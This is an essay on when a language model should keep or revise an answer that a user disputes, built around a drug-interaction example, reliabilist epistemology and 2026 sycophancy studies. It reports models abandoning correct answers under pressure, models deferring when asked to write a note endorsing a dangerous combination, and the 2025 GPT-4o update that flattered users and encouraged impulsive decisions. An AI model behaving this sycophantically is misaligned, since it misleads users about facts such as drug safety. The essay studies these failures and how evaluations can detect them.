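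A model without such a reason doesn't have to agree with the user, but it should become less confident and, if it can, look the drugs up. Even if its confidence fell from 95% to 60%, it would still be sensible to tell him not to take the two drugs together until he has asked a pharmacist. This makes the access requirement less alarming than it sounds, though a model that lost confidence at every unsupported objection would be less useful to other people who ask about drugs.

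### Putting the results in the model's instructions

The surgeon could write Truetemp a letter that describes the device and how well it did in tests. Truetemp could then cite the letter to the visitor. Developers can do much the same by describing a test on drug interactions in the system prompt and stating that the model answered 95% of the questions correctly.

A model given a summary of its developers' evaluations would still be taking their word for the result, but requiring it to go through every test question itself would be too strict. Doctors often rely on a published summary of a trial without seeing the patients' records. The evaluation summary does need enough detail to be usable, such as the kinds of question the developers asked, so that the model can judge whether a new question is similar. The model can't judge this from a prompt that only describes it as reliable.

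One way to test whether a model has gained a reason or only a disposition is to discredit the reason. Suppose the developers add a note to the prompt saying that the examiners' answer key was full of mistakes. A model that was using the score as a reason should now be less confident. If it stays just as firm, the score probably only triggered a habit of standing its ground.

Developers could also give the model the most relevant parts of its record instead of an overall score. Xiao and colleagues tried something similar. They stored thousands of a model's past answers, each marked right or wrong. For each new answer from that model, they showed the five most similar entries to a different model, which estimated how likely the new answer was to be correct.

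With these examples, the second model, Qwen3-32B, was 81.1% accurate at predicting whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct, up from 78.0%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and the actual results, fell from about 16 percentage points to about 10. It improved by similar amounts when judging another model, Gemma3-27B. Its estimates depended on which record it saw, which suggests that it was using the record as evidence.

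But the benefit appeared mainly in larger models. Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment also suggests that supplying a record isn't always enough, since some models hardly changed their behaviour when they could see their earlier results. Qwen3-32B was judging another model's answers, with no answer of its own to defend and no user arguing with it. A model that can do this well won't necessarily use its own record well when a user has just told it that it is wrong.

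### Training the model on its own record

Truetemp could memorize the letter instead of keeping it in his pocket. Similarly, developers could train a model on its own documentation, including its test results. If the model can recall during the dispute that it did well on drug interactions, and can take this into account, it has a reason to hold firm, much as a person does when they remember an exam result.

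One practical difficulty is that developers have to test a model before they can train it on the results, so the report always describes a slightly earlier version. The training texts may also contain reports about many other models, and the model could recall the wrong one. Even if it recalls the right one, it may have learned only to repeat a sentence about its accuracy when asked. The faulty answer key is also a useful check here, because a model that learns the key was wrong should stop citing the result and become less confident.

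Developers could also train a model on the marked answers themselves. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 10,000 of Llama3.1-8B's answers. It learned to predict with 79.2% accuracy whether Llama3.1-8B was right, with a calibration error of under two percentage points. Asking for a confidence estimate without this training gave 76.4% accuracy and an error of 16 points. Their model trained on eight models' records reached 82.0% accuracy.

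Training seems to give the model something more like a disposition. The model is somewhat like an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is getting worse but doesn't remember most of the patients she learned from. Her judgment may be excellent, and a reliabilist would count it as fully justified. If she then discovered that a hospital where she trained had misdiagnosed hundreds of people, she could become more cautious in general, but she would struggle to work out which of her judgments to change. A model trained on thousands of badly marked answers would have the same difficulty.

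### Training confidence to match accuracy

Developers can also try to calibrate a model's stated confidence, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If a question about simvastatin counts as easy, a model might be less confident than it should be.

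*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that a model learns from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Developers can correct the mismatch from outside, for example by comparing the model's probabilities with its results on questions set aside for testing, then rescaling the probabilities to fit. If a separate program does the rescaling after the model has answered, users may see a more accurate probability, but the model gains nothing it can use in the dispute.

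A more ambitious method is to train the model to predict its own success. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then answers it many times. The training favours estimates close to the share of answers that were right. According to the paper, the model can't work out that share by itself, because somebody has to supply the correct answers. The training thus builds part of what the examiners know into the model's confidence.

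It is as if the surgeon adjusted the device so that Truetemp felt more confident when its reading was more likely to be right. Truetemp can now consult that feeling when the visitor objects. But he doesn't know that the feeling tracks accuracy, and for all he can tell it might be stubbornness.

Under Christensen's Independence principle, the model also can't rely on its confidence alone to defend a disputed answer. If the model is 95% sure that simvastatin and clarithromycin are dangerous together, that figure comes from the same processing that produced the answer, so it can't settle whether the processing went wrong. The fact that the model's confidence has matched its accuracy in the past could help, because that fact is independent of the dispute. But training may make the model's confidence match its accuracy without the model learning that it does. Developers could therefore train the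 model's confidence and also tell the model in the prompt how well that confidence matched its accuracy in tests. The model would then have an estimate for this particular answer and a reason to trust the estimate.

Confidence also has to affect what the model does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. Such a model might state that it is 40% sure and defend its answer exactly as it would at 95%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, claims in its title that confidence does influence how models act. In one part of that study, the researchers showed models their own earlier answers and had them choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without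 giving any reasoning. A rating like that could guide a model well even if the model could say nothing to justify it, so influencing behaviour is not enough to make the rating a reason that the model could offer the user.

A well-calibrated model's confidence may still be a poor guide to which subjects it is good at. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compared two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The larger one was better calibrated on individual questions and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which kinds of task it did best on. The researchers also estimated each model's accuracy on a task from a small set of marked examples, and adding examples improved the estimates for every model they tested. A modest set of marked answers may therefore be a better guide to whether a model is good at drug interactions than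 the model's own confidence, even after training has made that confidence more reliable.

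## What evaluations say about one disputed answer

Suppose the simvastatin model can recall its score of 95% on drug interactions and use it as a reason to hold firm. The score is an average over questions that nobody disputed, and the user has disputed this one. How much the score supports the disputed answer depends on what the developers' test measured and on how often users who object are right.

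### Accuracy, calibration and challenge tests

An accuracy test measures how often a model's answers are right. A calibration test measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a challenge test, examiners dispute the model's answers and record how it responds.

The 95% comes from an accuracy test, which can't distinguish the answer about simvastatin from any other answer about drug interactions. A calibration test can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first reports 95% confidence in every answer. The second reports 99% confidence in 900 answers, of which 891 are right, and 59% confidence in the other 100, of which 59 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence helps anyone find the mistakes.

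Accuracy and calibration tests don't show what happens when a user objects, because they end before anyone disagrees. A model that never changes its answer when challenged could get the same scores as one that always does. High confidence doesn't guarantee firmness either. In *Room to Reconsider*, when a user doubted correct answers without giving a reason, the small open model Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of those it had given with at least 90% confidence.

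A model's calibration can also change during a conversation. Tran compared calibration error before and after a single message from the user. The error fell for the confidence the model stated in words, rose for the probability it assigned to its own wording, and hardly changed when the model judged whether its answer was true. A good calibration score on undisputed questions may therefore not describe the model's confidence after an objection.

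A challenge test seems more relevant, but it can show whether a model holds firm more often when it is right only if it scores correctness as well as counting changed answers. Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and each keeps 900 of its answers when users object. One model changes all 50 of its wrong answers and 50 of its right ones, so it still has 950 right answers. The other changes 100 right answers and keeps all its mistakes, which leaves it with 850 right answers. A test that counted only changes would score both models at 90% for holding firm.

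*Room to Reconsider* gives a simple rule for reading such a test. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers that the model then abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Challenging every answer changes the model's accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is a gain only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). On questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-4B started with 66% right, abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. It ended up 5.7 percentage points more accurate. If a model that started at 95% had the same two rates, it would lose almost 11 points, because it would have so many more right answers to lose. To break even at 95%, a model must be 19 times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a right answer. So a very accurate model has more reason to be firm, though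 its rates under challenge may also be quite different from those of a small model.

The results depend heavily on the test's design. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (short pieces of text) in reply to the challenge, it corrected 12.3% of its mistakes, and its accuracy fell slightly. Another small model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to choose immediately, but abandoned almost 20% of its correct answers when it could write a full reply. Developers who tested only its immediate answers would have missed these reversals, which users would see in its full replies. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least when its replies were short.

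Even with full replies, the evaluation differs from real use because the examiners challenged every answer, whereas users choose which ones to dispute. For developers, *a* should be the share of *disputed* answers that are right, which may be lower than 95%.

### The model and the user as two thermometers

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks how people should weigh their own beliefs against someone else's. We often treat another person's belief as a more or less reliable indicator of the facts, like a thermometer reading. If I should treat my own beliefs the same way, it seems I can't reasonably trust them over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

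If White's comparison extends to models, the user's answer and the model's are both readings, and an onlooker has to decide between them. The developers' test results look like the prior reason White describes. A short calculation shows how strong that reason is for a yes/no question.

Suppose the question is whether the two drugs are safe to take together. Let *m* be the probability that the model answers such a question correctly, and *u* the probability that the user does. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Since there are only two possible answers, the model and the user disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the model is right is *m*(1 − *u*), and the probability that only the user is right is *u*(1 − *m*). Given that they disagree, the probability that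 the model is right is therefore

*m*(1 − *u*) / [*m*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *m*)]

If the model is right 95% of the time and the user 70% of the time, 1,000 questions would on average turn out like this:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 665 | 285 |
| Model wrong | 35 | 15 |

The model and the user disagree on 320 questions, and the model is right on 285 (89%) of them. The user's objection therefore lowers the probability that the warning is correct from 95% to 89%. The model should keep its answer but be slightly less sure of it, which is close to holding firm.

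Now suppose the dispute is about a subject on which the model is right only 60% of the time, while the user is still right 70%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model alone is right on 180 and the user alone on 280. The model's chance of being right in a dispute is then 39%, so it should move towards the user's answer.

The model is more likely to be right than the user exactly when *m* is greater than *u*, because *m*(1 − *u*) > *u*(1 − *m*) simplifies to *m* > *u*. If the user is right half the time, the disagreement is no evidence either way, and the model's chance of being right stays at *m*. If both are right 95% of the time, that chance is 50%, as it is for Christensen's two friends with the restaurant bill. If the model is right 95% of the time and the user 99%, it falls to 16%.

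Models and users probably do not make mistakes independently, since both may have picked up the same misconception from the same websites. Shared mistakes change the model's chance of being right in a dispute, but the party with the better record is still more likely to be right. In the example, the user is wrong on 300 questions and the model on 50. When both are wrong about a yes/no question they agree, so each shared mistake removes one dispute in which the model would have been right and one in which the user would have been right. With no shared mistakes, the model is right in 300 of 350 disputes, or 86%. With 40 shared mistakes, it is right in 260 of 270, or 96%.

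When a question has more than two possible answers, the model is less likely to be right in a disagreement, because both it and the user can be wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the user 50% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the model is right 43% of the time and the user 29%. The model is more likely than the user to be right, but it is still probably wrong, so it should look the answer up rather than simply defend the one it gave.

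A well-calibrated model can also use its confidence in the particular answer instead of its overall score. Suppose the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and those it gives with 59% confidence are right 59% of the time. An objection from a user who is right 70% of the time would lower the first probability to about 98% and the second to about 38%. The model could then reasonably keep its warning about simvastatin and give way about an obscure herbal remedy, even if the same user disputed both.

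### What developers don't know about the user

Developers may know *m*, but they rarely know *u*, because users don't take a test before they object. Both probabilities also depend on how difficult the question is, and *m* may have changed if the facts have changed since developers tested the model.

A rough estimate of *u*, the user's accuracy, can be enough. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and its errors are independent of the user's. When the two disagree, the model is at least 80% likely to be right as long as the user is right less than about 83% of the time. If the developers are confident that few of their users do that well on drug interactions, they don't need a better estimate.

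The developers could also study past disputes instead of estimating *u*. If pharmacists marked a sample of answers that users had disputed, the developers could use the share that were right as *a* in the break-even rule.

That can change whether challenges raise or lower a model's accuracy. On science questions from school exams, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers when challenged and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones, so challenges raise its accuracy if fewer than about 93% of the challenged answers are right. If the simvastatin model had the same two rates and examiners challenged all its answers, 95% of which are right, it would lose about one point of accuracy. But if users objected only when they disagreed, and their own answers were right 70% of the time, 89% of the challenged answers would be right, and the model would gain about two points on those. This assumes that the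 model abandons and corrects answers at the same rates in real disputes as in the test, which developers would have to check.

The calculation also leaves out the user's reasons for objecting. Before he gives one, the odds that the model is right are 285 to 35, or about 8 to 1. He might then say that the leaflet in the box permits the combination. If users make this kind of claim five times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, a 62% chance that the model is right. If they make it ten times as often, the user is more likely to be right than the model.

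Nobody knows these ratios for real arguments, and a model that can look up the leaflet doesn't need them. A bad argument may even be evidence that the model is right. If the user argues that antibiotics never affect other medicines, he shows that he knows little about the subject, so *u* should be lower than the developers assumed.

Tran's experiments show how strongly models respond to what a user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when the user asked again. Further requests, a new conversation and the option of declining to answer fixed at most two of them. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. But plausible wrong answers from the user also replaced many right ones. In another test, Tran gave four models a sentence retrieved by a search program. Sentences that didn't contain the answer rarely fixed a mistake,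 but in the worst case they led a model to drop 70% of its correct answers. The models treated even sentences with little bearing on the question as evidence.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our reasoning capacities like any other instrument can't coherently handle rational uncertainty about what rationality itself requires. The simvastatin dispute mostly avoids this problem, because the user is questioning a pharmacological fact and the developers can count how often the model gets such facts right. The problem would return if the model were unsure how much weight it should give a leaflet against a textbook, because an accuracy score doesn't settle that question.

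### How models respond when someone objects

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 models respond to several kinds of challenge. They prepared 210 questions asking for facts, explanations or advice about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. After a model answered, the researchers challenged it by, for example, denying its claim, demanding better grounds or saying it was not qualified to advise. Each challenge had mild, medium and strong versions. This produced 2,310 scenarios and, across the 14 models, 32,340 responses.

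The models maintained their original claim in 65% of the responses, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with another claim in 1.5%. Models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of responses, while DeepSeek 7B, a small and much older model, did so in 40%. The GPT-5.2 figure needs some caution because the paper reports that GPT-5.2 helped to write the questions and was not used to answer them, but then includes it among the models that did.

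A model counted as maintaining its claim whether the claim was true or false, so these results describe what models do without showing whether they were right to hold firm. Using two other models as judges, the researchers estimated that about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned its claim on those questions was usually giving up a true one. But only about 40 of the 980 factual answers were wrong, and the main results don't report those separately. The advice questions have no single correct answer to check against.

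Philippe Laban and colleagues first published an early challenge test in 2023, which is now mainly of historical interest. According to Alnasser and colleagues, models in that test reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Comparing the 46% with more recent figures would not show how much models have improved, because the two studies used very different questions and challenges.

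Alnasser and colleagues also found that a model's firmness depends on the kind of objection. When users flatly denied a factual claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood by it 23 percentage points more often than usual, while DeepSeek 7B did so 25 points less often than usual. If developers test a model only with denials, they may learn little about how it responds when a user questions its competence.

A model can also maintain its claim while referring the user to someone else. In 57% of responses to challenges about health advice, the models transferred authority to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor. If the simvastatin model repeated its warning and suggested asking a pharmacist, the researchers would record both that it maintained its claim and that it transferred authority. This seems a good response to a user whose reliability is unknown, but a test that recorded only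 whether the model backed down would miss the referral.

An apology is weak evidence that a model has changed its answer. A third of the responses contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim, which users may find confusing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studied five languages, found that models tend to reject false claims indirectly and mix in some agreement. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a user's misconception. So even if a model could keep every correct answer in a challenge test, a user who read its polite reply might still take both drugs.

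### Yielding to uncertainty and to better sources

According to the thermometer calculation, a model should yield more readily when it is less likely to be right and when the person who disagrees is more reliable. Two studies from 2026 tested similar conditions.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. They then offered each model a new option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that and its original answer. On medical treatment questions, models switched in 24.5% of cases on average when they had given the same answer every time, and in 35.1% when their answers had varied. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 9.8% and 16.3%. Models also tended to switch more often when the suggestion was attributed to an attending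 physician or a panel of senior economists.

Guo and colleagues call switching from a completely consistent answer "pure sycophancy". This seems too strong, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and the standard prompt only asked it to consider an alternative. The experiment also couldn't show that yielding when uncertain is a good policy. The new option was always wrong, so no switch could improve an answer, and the researchers didn't separate initially correct answers from incorrect ones. Their advice to developers does fit the calculation. They recommend that an assistant for physicians be more open to correction than one for patients, who generally know less medicine and so have a lower *u*.

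Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to users is part of a more general process by which models revise their answers in response to new information in a conversation. They tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, on questions the models had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its apparent source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

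In one version, the prompt stated how often the source had been right on previous questions, a figure much like *u*. The models followed the source more often when this figure was higher, so they can use a stated track record to adjust at least in the right direction, though they may adjust too much. However, the prompt described the source's record, not the model's own.

The researchers also varied whether they told the models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how far the models followed the user's mistaken belief, which counts against the idea that they agreed only to please their reader.

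### Testing for firmness alone

Shapira and colleagues then compared models on a mixed set of questions. For half of them, the model had answered correctly and the added claim was wrong. For the other half, the model had answered wrongly and the added claim was right. When the user made the claim, Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a trustworthy source made it, the rates were 27% and 98%.

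If Opus 5 adopted 27% of the source's claims overall, and half of the source's claims were right, it accepted at most about half of the right ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted almost every claim, including nearly all the wrong ones. The responses to users alone would suggest that Opus 5 had much better judgment, but the averages don't show whether it kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones, which developers would need to know about the simvastatin model. Instructions not to defer to users lowered both rates together, so a developer could use them to raise a model's firmness score while making it less responsive to good sources.

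Training can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in two ways. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one without support. If its first answer was wrong, the researchers showed it a reference note that supported the right one. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers to fact-checking questions under pressure, it yielded 33 percentage points less often. But it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading the note, which a test of firmness alone would not have shown.

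Training a model to hold firm doesn't always make it less willing to learn from the notes. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training made Llama-3.1-8B both firmer under pressure and more willing to learn from them. Training for both aims at once reduced the conflict between them, but didn't remove it for every model and subject. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on that half of the test. Developers would need to include some misleading notes to find out whether a model can tell good evidence from bad.

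*Room to Reconsider* describes a more direct intervention, which altered Qwen3-4B's internal states to make it keep its answers. When the model answered immediately, the change eliminated the 6.1% of cases in which it gave up a right answer. The change also cut the model's corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. The researcher then applied the change only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, which improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Applying it with knowledge of which answers were actually right improved accuracy by 6.9 points. Most of the potential benefit therefore depended on identifying right answers more reliably than the classifier did.

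Shapira and colleagues hold that whether a model should revise an answer depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. This is a problem for scoring the model's responses by correctness. Suppose a reliable reference work mistakenly lists simvastatin and clarithromycin as safe together, and the model withdraws its warning about combining them after reading it. A challenge test would count this as a failure, although the model may have responded sensibly to the evidence it had.

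This is a fair point about a single dispute. Over many disputes, though, good evidence should lead to the truth more often than not, so a model that responds well to evidence should end up with more right answers than one that responds badly. Developers can therefore reasonably compare policies by scoring correctness, but this is a much less reliable way to judge whether the model responded well to one particular user.

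Some evaluations score models without judging whether their answers are true. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent opinion. It tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. A score of 20 means the model's expressed support moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, scores for the leading developers' main models in August 2026 ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2.

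A score of zero isn't evidence that a model is right, since a model that told everyone the same falsehood would also score zero. Zero isn't always the ideal score either. By the thermometer calculation, a user's opinion should leave the model's confidence unchanged only if the user is right no more often than chance. A model should give some weight to a pharmacist's opinion about drug interactions, for example. Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were unlikely to have evidence that the model lacked, so low scores are a sensible aim there.

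Botas and colleagues also found that every model deferred more when the user assigned it a task than when the user was discussing the claim. Claude Fable 5's score rose from about zero to 19, and other main models scored as high as 70. Instead of arguing, a user who rejects the simvastatin warning might ask the model to write a note telling his mother that she can take both drugs. A model that stood firm in a challenge test might write it.

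Some disputes have no answer that examiners could mark as correct. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models about 78 moral dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Most of the models moved readily towards positions close to their own and much less towards distant ones. Nobody can mark these changes as corrections or mistakes, as a pharmacist could with an answer about simvastatin, so *m* and *u* have no agreed values. In a similar experiment with four of the models on 17 factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared. A model's firmness in moral arguments may therefore be a poor guide to its firmness when a user disputes a fact.

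## When the evaluations do not match the conversations

Developers who test a model on drug interactions have to choose the questions, and their users will ask different ones. Some users will ask about rare drugs, write in another language or argue for an hour before mentioning that the patient is pregnant. A model that answered 95% of the test questions correctly may do better or worse in real conversations, and the size of the difference depends partly on which conversations one counts.

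### One answer, many classes

The warning about simvastatin belongs to several groups of the model's answers: those about drug interactions, those about antibiotics, those that pharmacology references confirm, and those that users have disputed. The model's accuracy may differ between these groups. Philosophers call a group used to calculate reliability a reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing the right one the reference class problem.

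The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrow classes contain few cases. If the model got 950 of 1,000 questions right, a standard 95% confidence interval puts its true accuracy between about 93% and 96%. Perhaps only 20 of those questions were about antibiotics and statins (the drug family that includes simvastatin). If the model got 19 of them right, its score is again 95%, but the interval now runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

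The advice also doesn't help when two classes of questions overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the model is right on 98% of questions about antibiotics and 80% of questions about very old patients, and the test had no questions about both. A user then disputes an answer about a 90-year-old who is taking an antibiotic. Both figures apply to this answer, and the test results give no reason to prefer either.

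Developers can do more about this than someone judging a single case, because thousands of their users may ask about old people and antibiotics. They can have pharmacists mark a sample of those answers. If 88% are right, both earlier figures were wrong for this group, and the developers have a better one. Someone could divide the group again, for example by kidney function, so which group a single answer belongs in will always be open to dispute. But when two figures disagree about a large number of users, developers can resolve the disagreement by measuring.

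### The generality problem

For reliabilists, the choice of class affects whether a belief is justified at all. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain that lead to her belief happen only once, so it makes little sense to call them reliable. Only a type of process can be reliable, and hers belongs to endlessly many types. She is forming a belief by sight and classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. Because she is looking through a pane of glass, she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable.

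Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism has no implications for Smith's belief until reliabilists specify which type counts, and that they must do so by a general principle. A theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races would be empty if its defenders named that type only after each race. Developers would make the same mistake if, after a dispute, they classified a correct answer as recall of well-documented pharmacology and a mistaken one as speculation about an unusual patient. The model would then look reliable whether its answers were right or wrong.

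The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to find a principle for deciding when two beliefs come from the same type of process. Lyons proposes that they do if the mind follows the same steps to reach them and the factors that affect those steps, such as the lighting, are the same. It is hard to know what this would imply for a language model. The same weights produce both a warning about simvastatin and a limerick, so on one reading everything the model writes comes from the same type of process.

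James Beebe's proposal has the opposite weakness. He would keep dividing a type as long as the resulting parts differ in how often their beliefs are true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this may end with one type containing only true beliefs and another containing only false ones. Every correct answer, even a lucky guess, would then count as perfectly reliable.

Olsson prefers to rely on how ordinary people classify things. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people asked to name an object nearly always chose a word at the same middle level, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later found that people also tend to agree on which verb describes how someone reached a belief. But people have had very little practice describing a chat assistant's thinking compared with one another's, so they may not agree about whether the model remembered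 its warning, worked it out or guessed.

Another proposal is to keep the type broad but measure its reliability over a restricted range of cases. Image classifiers show why some restriction is necessary. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested one that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions, and found that it misclassified them in 97% of possible positions. Such a system is unreliable over all possible pictures, yet people can surely learn from it that an ordinary photograph contains a bus. On this proposal, the warning about simvastatin is warranted if the model is reliable on similar questions and on questions with similar answers.

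However, the range of questions must not be chosen to produce good results. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets the right answer for 2 × 2, but that doesn't make the method reliable even there. With this condition, the proposal suits evaluations well, because developers can reword a question or replace one statin with another and see whether the model is still right. The proposal doesn't specify how similar the questions must be.

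Conee and Feldman think that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Goldman replies that people judge reliability all the time without one. He imagines Henry watching Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can tell that her technique is reliable, even if he can't describe it. This is a fair reply for developers who want to know whether a model is generally good at pharmacology, but it is less helpful in a dispute. If Geraldine now has to shoot from the halfway line, Henry needs to know whether the shots he watched were at all like this one.

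Michael Bishop argues that philosophers who reject reliabilism face the problem too, because it arises for any theory on which people can justify a belief by knowing that they reached it through reliable reasoning. A model that recalls its score and uses it as a reason to hold firm would be justifying its answer in this way. So even a model with access to its developers' evidence has to know which figure applies to the disputed answer.

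### Easy questions and hard ones

Suppose that 80% of the questions in a drug-interaction test are easy and 20% are hard, and that all of them are yes/no questions. On the easy ones, the model is right 99% of the time and a typical user 95%. On the hard ones, the model is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. Within each group, their errors are independent. The model's overall score is 93.2%. If both of them answered 10,000 such questions, these would be the average results:

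| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the model is right | 396 | 560 |
| Only the user is right | 76 | 360 |
| Disagreements | 472 | 920 |
| Model's share of disagreements won | 84% | 61% |

Hard questions make up a fifth of the test but about 66% of the disagreements, because people and models seldom disagree about questions they both find easy. The model is right in 69% of all disagreements, far below its test score of 93.2%, even though it is more accurate than the user on both easy and hard questions.

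The overall figures alone, 93.2% for the model and 88% for the user, give 65% in the formula for yes/no disagreements. That is close to the true average of 69%, so it might be good enough for developers who want a single policy for every dispute. But it is far too low for a dispute about an easy question, where the right figure is 84%. The simvastatin question is probably easy, since reference works describe the interaction, so the model may have better grounds for holding firm than its overall score suggests.

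Now suppose that the user is a specialist who is right on 85% of hard questions. When the same model disagrees with this user on those questions, it is right only 29% of the time, although its score is still 93.2%. If it held firm against this user because of that score, it would usually be wrong.

### How far a score can mislead

If developers know roughly how the mix of questions in their test differs from the mix that users ask, they can put a limit on the error. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of test questions that are of type *i*, *q*ᵢ the share of users' questions of that type, and *a*ᵢ the model's accuracy on it. Assume that *a*ᵢ is the same in the test and in real use. The model's accuracy in the test is then the sum of *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over all types, and its accuracy in real use is the sum of *q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The difference between them is

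Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)*a*ᵢ

The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. This is the share of test questions that developers would have to replace to match what users ask. Since each *a*ᵢ is between 0 and 1, each replacement can change the number of right answers by at most one. The two accuracies therefore differ by at most the total variation distance.

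Suppose half of users' questions are hard, compared with a fifth of the test. The distance is 0.3, so real accuracy can't be more than 30 percentage points below the score. It is actually 84.5%, which is 8.7 points below the score. The limit is loose because it allows for a model that gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Developers who know the highest and lowest *a*ᵢ can get a tighter limit by multiplying the distance by the gap between them. Here that gives 0.3 × 0.29, or exactly 8.7 points.

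The bound covers the questions users ask, but not the answers they dispute. In the example, 34% of disputes are about easy questions and 66% about hard ones. If the model kept its usual accuracy in each group, it would be right in 80% of disputes. It is right in only 69%, because even among equally difficult questions, users object more often when the model is wrong. This breaks the assumption behind the bound, so adjusting the mix of easy and hard questions is not enough to fix it. Developers would have to grade some answers that users have actually disputed.

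The justification also fails if developers define their types of question too broadly. A pharmacology test in English may include the right proportions of easy and hard questions and still be a poor guide to the model's answers in Amharic, if the model learned much less pharmacology from Amharic texts. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. Accuracy was about 99% for lighter-skinned men and as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women, so the systems would have scored very well on a test that used mostly photographs of lighter-skinned men.

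Treating each language as a separate type shows how uncertain the model's overall accuracy is. If the model scores 95% in English and developers haven't tested it in the languages of the other 30% of its users' questions, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. The lower figure is unrealistic because it assumes the model gets every question wrong in languages it can write, but only tests in those languages can provide a better estimate.

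### What OpenAI's tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

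OpenAI had tested the update on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests were mostly about malicious users. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

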